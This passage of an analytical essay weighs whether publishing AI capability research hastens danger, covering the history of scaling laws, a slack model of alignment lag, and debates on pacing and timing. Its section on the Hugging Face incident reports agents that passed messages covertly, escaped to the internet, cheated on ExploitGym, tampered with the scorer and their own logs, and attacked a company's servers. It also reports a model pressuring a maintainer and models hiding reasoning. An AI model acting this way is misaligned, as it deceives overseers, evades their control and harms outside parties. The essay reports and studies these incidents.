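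Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of this size. Algorithmic knowledge wasn't much of an obstacle, since most of it was public. He estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including trial and error. Meta's later total was about $6 million, partly because chips had improved.

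He also estimated what the published details saved. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying them instead of searching for its own, and such a disclosure generally saves around 8% of the compute needed for a replication. OpenAI didn't release its training code, which set EleutherAI back perhaps two months and Meta two weeks.

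Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that very large language models were useful and that the benefits of scaling were predictable. After learning this from GPT-3, they built their own. He guesses that without the relevant papers, another developer would have needed six months (90% interval: one to 18 months) to either discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3.

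### The recipe and the proof that scaling pays

A publication can give instructions for doing something or show that it is worth doing, and many papers do both. Instructions save time for teams that have already decided to go ahead, while proof that something works persuades other teams and their funders to start.

The transformer paper was mainly a recipe, and it showed results only on translation and a grammar task. The Chinchilla paper was also a recipe, and an unusually easy one to follow, because developers only had to train a smaller model on more data. Kaplan's paper contained a faulty recipe but good evidence that scaling improves models. GPT-3 then showed the same thing with a model so large that the result was hard to ignore.

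Cottier's ranking of what sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models fits this distinction. It puts publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated compute and free software tools. Google searches for GPT-3 took off in July 2020, when early users of OpenAI's paid service began posting examples of the model writing software. The publicity didn't come from the paper, which OpenAI had deliberately made dull. For about six weeks after it appeared, searches stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak.

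Investors also responded to demonstrations. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions about them. He had been the main holdout at Microsoft, which then invested $1 billion. The demonstration came nine months before the scaling-law paper. The paper could add a curve showing funders that the next model would also improve, and by roughly how much.

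This limits what an author can achieve by leaving out details. If the main effect of a publication is to persuade a rich competitor that an approach works, withholding the code or the hyperparameters will delay that competitor by only a few weeks. To prevent the effect, the author would have to hide the result itself, and usually the product as well.

### What silence would have bought

Keeping the transformer secret would not have slowed Google, but it might have slowed OpenAI a good deal. The nearest published alternative, a single ConvS2S model, scored about two points lower than the base transformer on the English-to-German translation test and needed three times the compute. OpenAI could have tried scaling up ConvS2S, or waited for someone else to combine the known techniques. Google would also have struggled to keep the secret, since two of the eight authors had left by the time the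 paper came out, and the other six have left since.

Nobody has measured how long it would have taken to rediscover the transformer. One to two years seems a reasonable guess, given how many groups were trying to get rid of recurrence. An 18-month delay would have moved the first GPT from mid-2018 to the end of 2019. Developers starting in 2019 would later have made up some of that delay, because better chips would have let them scale up faster.

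Withholding the scaling-law paper alone could hardly have delayed rivals by more than four months, because GPT-3 appeared four months later and demonstrated the same point more forcefully. A longer delay would have required OpenAI to withhold GPT-3 too, and Cottier's guess of six months is for withholding both. The idea was also reaching rivals through staff. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, brought with him a memo arguing for larger language models. He told Cottier that DeepMind had started to scale up before GPT-3 was public, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

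Universities and small companies would have lost almost no capability if either scaling paper had gone unpublished, because they couldn't afford to act on the result. OpenAI would have moved at the same speed because it already had the scaling law and the model.

The Chinchilla correction was worth three to seven months to anyone training a very large model, who could use it immediately. But a large laboratory could have found the mistake itself with a few hundred fairly small training runs. Google, OpenAI and others were spending millions of dollars on each large model, so they had a strong reason to check. Keeping the correction secret would probably have delayed other laboratories by less than a year, and DeepMind would have received most of the benefit. Even so, Cottier considered insights of this size worth withholding. He guessed that private discussions among the top developers had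 a 20% chance of leading them to publish one fewer such insight per year.

### The charge against the scaling researchers

Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and their co-author Tom Brown helped found Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Some critics who share their worries about AI accuse them of doing more than almost anyone to speed it up. The critics say these researchers scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3 when nobody else was prepared to, then published the evidence that drew competitors in. Google's executives, for instance, rejected a proposal by their head of research, Jeff Dean, to pool the company's computing for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

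The researchers and their allies have argued in their defence that somebody else would soon have scaled up language models anyway, and that being ahead would give them time to make powerful models safe before release. Inside OpenAI, Amodei argued for scaling as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately. He wanted a model capable enough to discuss human values with the people training it.

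Paul Christiano, who also worked on safety at OpenAI, has defended early progress because it reduces hardware overhang. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, whoever later builds advanced AI can scale it up abruptly, which gives society less time to adjust. In hindsight, he thinks this effect was real, and he guesses that it outweighs all the extra direct work the safety community could have done if AI progress had been slower. The critics answer that early scaling increased demand for chips and led Nvidia to make more, so it added to the supply of hardware as well as using it up.

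These defences don't support publication equally well. A developer that wants a lead in order to work on safety should keep its scaling laws to itself, since publishing them helps rivals close the gap. The overhang argument does favour publishing, because it is an argument for the whole field using the available hardware early. The claim that others would have done it anyway depends on how much later they would have done it, and the evidence is mixed. DeepMind was already scaling up, which suggests a delay of months. Google's executives had the means and still waited more than two years after GPT-3, which suggests that without OpenAI they might have waited longer.

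The critics are probably right that this group sped up the field, but their criticism applies much more to GPT-3 and the products built on it than to the scaling-law paper. Scaling curves can also support the case for a slower pace, as Kaplan's did in December 2026.

### Judging a paper before anyone knows its effects

Even more careful historical research can't remove the guesswork from these estimates. Once a method is published, other researchers have no reason to invent it, so we can't observe how long they would have taken. Cottier's range of one to 18 months is a judgement informed by interviews and trends in compute, and he describes much of his data as highly uncertain.

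The transformer and the scaling laws are also a biased sample, since people study them because they turned out to matter. An OpenAI researcher in January 2020 who looked at the reception of the Baidu paper would have expected little reaction to another set of power laws, and so would have underestimated the effect of publishing. Someone who judged every later scaling paper by what followed GPT-3 would overestimate it.

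"Attention Is All You Need" offered even less evidence for predicting the transformer's effect. It tested the transformer on translation and grammar, and co-author Shazeer later told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how well transformers transferred to other tasks. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests would have hidden most of the advantage anyway. The transformer was also unusual, since most of the scale-independent innovations they examined reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. For a typical improvement to an architecture or training method, that figure is a better starting estimate than anything in the transformer's history, unless tests at several sizes show the gain growing.

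## The case that faster is worse: alignment lags behind capability

The main argument that speeding up AI progress does harm is that developers may be able to build dangerous systems before they know how to align them, and that every finding that speeds up capability leaves less time to learn how. Powerful AI arriving a few weeks sooner isn't harmful in itself.

### The slack model

Let Tc be the date when AI becomes capable enough to do catastrophic damage if its alignment fails, and Ta the date when developers have alignment methods good enough to prevent that. Slack is Tc − Ta, the amount of time by which the methods come first. If it is negative, developers have the dangerous system before the methods are ready and must either hold it back or improvise.

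A publication can bring both dates forward. If it moves Tc by d months and Ta by a months, the new slack is

(Tc − d) − (Ta − a) = (Tc − Ta) + (a − d).

The publication therefore changes slack by a − d. Suppose dangerous capability is 30 months away and adequate alignment is 36 months away, so slack is −6 months. If one group publishes a more efficient training method, it might bring dangerous capability forward by two months, and alignment by half a month because alignment researchers get better models. Slack would then fall from −6 to −7.5 months. If another group instead publishes a way to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down, it might bring alignment forward by three months, and dangerous capability by one month because developers also use the method to find faults in their training. Slack would then rise from −6 to −4 months.

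Nobody knows either date this precisely. If slack is normally distributed with a mean of −6 months and a standard deviation of 12 months, alignment has a 31% chance of arriving in time. Publishing the training method lowers that chance to 27%. With a mean of −60 months, the chance is practically zero whether or not the group publishes. With a mean of +24 months, publishing lowers it only from 97.7% to 97.0%. So a single publication matters most to people who expect a close outcome. Someone convinced that alignment will come many years too late has little reason in this model to worry about one paper, except that it brings the bad outcome nearer.

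### Why pessimists expect capability to gain more

Pessimists expect d to exceed a for most capability findings. Their simplest reason is that far more people work on capability than on alignment, so most people who adopt a new method will use it to build more capable models.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a finding that made every researcher 10% more productive would speed up capability and alignment research by 10% each, however many people worked in each field. It is stronger for findings that help capability directly. A better training method immediately gives a developer a stronger model for the same money, while alignment researchers benefit only if the stronger model helps them in their work.

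The other reason is that alignment work has to be done in sequence. Researchers have to notice a failure, find a remedy, and then check that it works in new situations without damaging the model's other abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe this as a slow loop that still depends on human researchers' time. Extra staff can run more loops at once but can't start the second step before the first has finished. Some failures also appear only in stronger models, so researchers can't study them before those models exist.

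Developers can speed up capability research by buying more chips and testing many ideas at once, although a large training run can still take months. They can tell that an idea worked as soon as prediction error falls. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure, because a model may behave well only while it suspects it is being tested.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The incident that did the most to persuade people that alignment lags behind capability happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training research models for internal use. In many of the training environments, agents had no internet access and no permitted way to communicate. They learned to leave messages for each other on a server that supplied software packages, then found a flaw that let them reach the internet through it.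 An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on the same server in early July didn't know what the messages meant. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

In one of the tests, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. On July 8, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board.

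The evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board in a week. Within four hours they had a cheat that produced the flag for any task. Some had read the published description of the test and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to disguise the cheat, tamper with the scorer and alter the records of their own actions.

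About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most often to find out how the scorer worked. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

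The best evidence for the pessimists comes from OpenAI's review of a training run that had contributed to the main model. As training went on, agents more often tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure and more often communicated with each other without authorisation. Training had rewarded some of this cheating. In this case, the process that made the model more capable also made it behave worse.

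However, OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the attack. In its tests with the instructions and software its customers get, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its monitors weren't running during the attack, and it estimates that its current ones would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, since METR and Redwood didn't examine its safeguards. If they are right, the incident was partly a failure to use existing methods. A slower pace would give companies time to put those methods in place, but bringing Ta forward with new research doesn't help a developer that leaves its safeguards switched off.

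### Other signs of a lag

OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) also describes, the model tried to slip malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but the attempt did no real damage.

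Checking whether a model is aligned is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When a model considers this, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

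One of those properties is that models write out their reasoning, where a person or another model can read it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes Ta hard to estimate. If methods that work on one model or task fail on the next, research does not steadily approach a fixed Ta, and rising capability can push Ta further away.

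Paul Christiano, who defended early progress on language models, also argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that training pushes AI systems towards goals that are easy to measure, which can differ from what people want. The agents on ExploitGym, which tried to fool the scorer instead of solving their tasks, fit that description.

### Evidence that alignment is keeping up

More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. AISI compared cheating by different developers' models in its cyber evaluations and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models didn't do it more often. It concluded that cheating depends a good deal on how a developer trains its model, which means developers can reduce it.

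Test awareness makes it harder to judge whether a newer model has really improved. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount a good result.

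The strongest evidence against a permanent lag is that AI can now do some alignment research. Chen and co-authors used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small budget and repeated the process. For all ten failures, their best methods brought significant improvements, which carried over to larger models and to a test the agents hadn't trained against. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference.

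If this holds more widely, a capability finding that improves research agents also brings Ta forward, perhaps by as much as it brings Tc forward. But the ten failures all had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. They contrast these failures with the problems pessimists care about most, where people can't reliably judge the answer, such as supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

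On this evidence, alignment lagged behind capability in 2026, in the sense that companies were running models they couldn't reliably keep within bounds. It is much less clear whether the lag is growing, because known faults are becoming easier to fix while hidden ones may be becoming harder to find.

### The turn towards pacing

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies thought capability was advancing too fast. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI's gains in capability without stopping them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

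The statement's signatories warn that AI capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text with reactions to it. By one count in the article, almost 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, thought the statement badly understated the danger. He thought better security and oversight would be no use against AI that was improving itself.

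OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to safety and security. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Amodei set out a plan on September 12. In January he had thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent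 network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed the essay within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Amodei limited the plan, saying that democracies shouldn't slow down by more than their lead over China.

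In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait per model generation is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that the company is six generations away from losing control. Six waits would then delay that loss by 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no other progress happens during them. Häggström wants any company that believes it may be building something catastrophic to stop, whatever its rivals do.

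In terms of the slack model, Häggström objects that six 14-day waits move Tc back by less than three months, when nobody knows whether alignment is three months or ten years behind. The Chinchilla correction supports his objection. It would have saved three to seven months if nobody else had found it, so one published finding that saved as much time could cancel all six waits. But Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, and the wait he wants required by law would total 360 to 540 days over the same six generations. That is long enough to matter if alignment is only about a year behind.

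### What pacing would mean for publication

These plans contain almost nothing about publishing research. The staff statement doesn't mention it, and neither Amodei's three steps nor his five principles include a rule on publishing capability findings. In his November essay, he counts publishing safety methods as a benefit, because other companies can then adopt them. He accepts that being the leading company "accelerates the field", but his remedy is to slow development.

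One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, came close to addressing the subject. He wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but that "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Someone who feels that way has an obvious reason not to publish such an improvement. Anthropic also cut parts of METR's October assessment to avoid speeding up other developers, which is closer to a publication policy than anything in these lists.

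The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 through a verified international slowdown, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

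This is consistent if the slowdown comes first. An enforced limit would set the pace of progress, so publishing a training method would hardly change Tc, while outside scrutiny might make Ta earlier. Without such a limit, the same openness would give every developer its rivals' best methods. Pessimists can therefore agree about the danger but take opposite positions on publication. Tamsin Leake has called on researchers to stop publishing.

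### Whether early speed-ups do less harm

Amodei thinks a slowdown that gave researchers an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are a rich source of evidence. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had nothing worthwhile to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

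If he is right, the harm of a speed-up depends on when it happens. Suppose models worth studying arrive in 12 months, dangerous capability arrives in 36, and alignment takes 30 months of work once those models exist. The table gives each date in months from now.

| Publication | Models worth studying | Dangerous capability | Adequate alignment | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 36 | 42 | −6 |
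| Two-month gain, published now | 10 | 34 | 40 | −6 |
| Two-month gain, published in month 20 | 12 | 34 | 42 | −8 |
| All capability progress 10% faster from now on | 10.9 | 32.7 | 40.9 | −8.2 |

An early one-off gain moves all three dates by the same amount, so it doesn't reduce the slack. The same gain after alignment work has begun reduces the slack by two months. An early finding still does harm if it permanently raises the rate of progress, because it shortens the period between the first useful models and the first dangerous ones. The transformer paper would have done little harm if it had only saved a fixed amount of compute. It looks more harmful if it led to the investment that has driven progress ever since, and the same goes for GPT-3.

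Amodei's claim is convenient for the head of a company that was building such models in 2023, but others share it. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who says that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but a six-month pause now might decide the outcome because agents have made the best alignment researchers much faster.

Weak models did teach researchers something, though. OpenAI explains the cheating behind the Hugging Face incident with an example from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race. So researchers had seen this kind of failure long before language models could hack anything. They didn't find a cure in those ten years, which gives Amodei some support. But companies, auditors and legislators could have used extra time in 2023 to prepare, and they didn't need a strong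 model to study for that. An extra month in 2023 would probably have been worth less than an extra month now, but it would still have been worth something.

### The test for a finding

An author who accepts this view needs to estimate how much sooner publication would bring dangerous capability, and how much sooner it would bring the alignment methods for dealing with it. The finding is an acceleration hazard if publication would speed up the capability more than the methods, alignment work is already under way, and slack may be close to zero. The author then has to weigh the lost slack against the benefits of publication, including the benefits of earlier AI that Bostrom counts in his work on timing.

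Whether to publish the 1.3-times training method from the earlier worked example depends on how far away dangerous capability is. If it is four months away, publication would take 23 days from alignment researchers, who could hardly gain as much from a slightly cheaper model, so a pessimist would withhold the method. If it is three years away, rediscovery would remove most of that loss, and even a pessimist might publish, provided the method didn't permanently speed up research. Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months for the internet takeover is nearer the first case, so an author working to that timetable can't rely on rediscovery to make publication harmless.

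## The case that faster is better: the cost of delay

The slack model leaves out the people who die while alignment research catches up. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could cure those conditions, more people would die if it arrived later, and an author who withholds a capability finding should count those deaths.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, which may kill a patient who will die of the disease without it. Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, but he objects to comparing its development with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

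### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would make life expectancy 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

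Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that probability the two options are equal, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives about the same expected lifespan as 40 years for certain.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

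Hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, so the practical question is how long to wait. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk. People die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The launch risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

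t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly speaking, waiting pays as long as another year of safety research removes more risk than people run of dying during that year. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
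|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and research moves at an intermediate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth it, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Discounting future years by 3% a year makes distant centuries worth less, which favours waiting. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the best wait would fall to zero. With a 50% initial risk, discounting raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, and adding the better life after launch lowers it to 6.7. Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at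 once, and this lengthens the waits somewhat.

Giving priority to the worse off shortens the optimal wait. In the formula, with a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, a person who expects to live ten more years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects 60 more should want to wait nearly 13 years. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. The result could reverse if dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom rejects that view because ill health is much of what makes extra years in old age unattractive, and rejuvenation would remove it.

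However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40 a year among eight billion people means about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. The rate is too high because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive now are unlikely to die soon. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes several years.

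### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations to later work. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In earlier research that did count future people, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doesn't accept this as a defence. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, and fears that policymakers will take it literally. He also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects most would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of everyone dying. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

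Häggström's guess about public opinion is untested, but the model leaves out something most people would care about. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. In the second case humanity survives and can recover, so anyone who cares even slightly about its future should see a large difference. The demand for consent makes sense for a decision to launch superintelligence, but it is harder to apply to publishing, because nobody could hold a world vote on each paper that might bring the launch forward by a day.

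A common reply to the cost-of-delay argument is that late benefits still arrive, whereas extinction is final. A cure that comes a year late helps everyone still alive and everyone born afterwards, but it comes too late for the about 62 million people who would die during that year. The reply still has force if we count only people now alive. If a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of today's eight billion people, on average, and at most 62 million would die because of it.

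### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, developers could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. In the first, developers work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). He deliberately doesn't define AGI precisely, but it roughly means AI with broad human-level ability. In the second, they have a system they could deploy widely but may choose to pause.

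He expects safety research to go fastest just after the second phase begins, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fairly rapid for another year or so, then slow down as the easier problems run out. He therefore argues that developers should reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it fully, usually for a few months or a small number of years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

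Bostrom writes about launch dates, but his conclusion has fairly clear consequences for publishing capability findings. Before AGI, publishing a finding brings the most productive period of safety research closer, so the speed-up counts in favour of publishing. Once a leading developer has AGI and is pausing, publication could help rivals catch up and cut the pause short. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than a similar change in AGI's arrival date. If so, wrongly publishing a finding during the pause would do more harm than wrongly withholding one before it.

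However, the two phases aren't independent. Rivals can still use a method after AGI if it was published before, which may leave the leader with less time to pause. When the first phase ends is also unclear. Early in 2026 Bostrom wrote that developers weren't yet able to launch full AGI. But Amodei later argued for a slowdown on the grounds that existing models are already worth studying, which is very close to Bostrom's description of the second phase. If Amodei is right, the time to go slowly has already begun.

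Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the effect of a delay late in AI development, between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Using the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning permanent loss of human control. In one policy, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the full-speed development path up to a year behind schedule. Because its computing power keeps growing, following that path takes a smaller share of it, and the developer uses the rest for more safety research. In the model, the risk falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

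In Bostrom's basic model, a year's delay gives the average person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If loss of control meant death, anyone who accepted Gan's figures should want the delay, even if they cared only about people now alive. But the 75% figure is a judgement, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and research may move to less scrupulous developers. A government may build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, or never lift it. Most of these dangers come from bans and don't apply to an author who withholds a paper. The overhang that Christiano described might still apply, if a valuable method stays secret while chips keep improving.

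### The accelerationists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes much further than Bostrom. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He gave car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as examples of problems AI could fix. His investment firm was still promoting the essay in January 2026, when it reissued a 2023 conversation about it as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

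Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a related movement that began online in 2022. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, see the growth of intelligence and energy use as a natural tendency that people should help along, and they trust markets to guide it better than regulators would. In their founding texts, they express no particular loyalty to biological life. Bostrom's calculation can't support that part of e/acc, because a world in which AI replaces humanity is a total loss under his assumptions.

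Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen with two questions: was anyone seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives AI might end? The first question is weaker now, because slowing general-purpose models would also slow the medical research that uses them. The second is still a good objection. Andreessen's claim covers any deceleration, but a delay that prevents a catastrophe could save far more lives than are lost by waiting. Bostrom's models allow for this, and in some of them the best delay is long.

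### Growth and the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) examines a similar trade-off between economic growth and extinction. It finds that the acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. In one version, AI brings very fast growth and a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute.

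If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, as economists often assume, the acceptable risk falls to about 2% or less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds very little tolerance for extinction risk under such assumptions, however much AI speeds up growth. But if AI also halved death rates, the cautious people in Jones's model would accept a risk of around 25%. The medical case for speed is therefore much stronger than the case based on wealth, which supports Bostrom's decision to focus on lifespans.

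A different argument is that faster progress makes extinction less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of catastrophe. Total risk then depends on how long the world spends at each level. If the world spends 20 years at a level with a 1% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. Spending only ten years there reduces the chance to about 10%. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain if it continues forever.

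Growth could also make people more willing to pay for safety. Poor societies accept danger in return for higher incomes, but rich ones already have plenty and have more to lose. Risk might therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

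Supporters of faster AI have welcomed this work. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) summarizes it as "growth builds its own seatbelts", and *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, cites it as evidence that going faster is often safer.

The argument fits AI capability findings less well than these summaries suggest. It works best when all technology speeds up together, including the technology that protects people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A published training method could have a similar, though much smaller, effect if alignment research can't speed up to match.

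Whether speed reduces risk also depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger lasts as long as the world remains at a certain stage of technology, getting through that stage faster reduces the total risk. If it comes from each step to a more powerful system, faster progress only brings the same risks sooner, and may increase them if taking several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them one by one. Misaligned AI could be dangerous in both ways.

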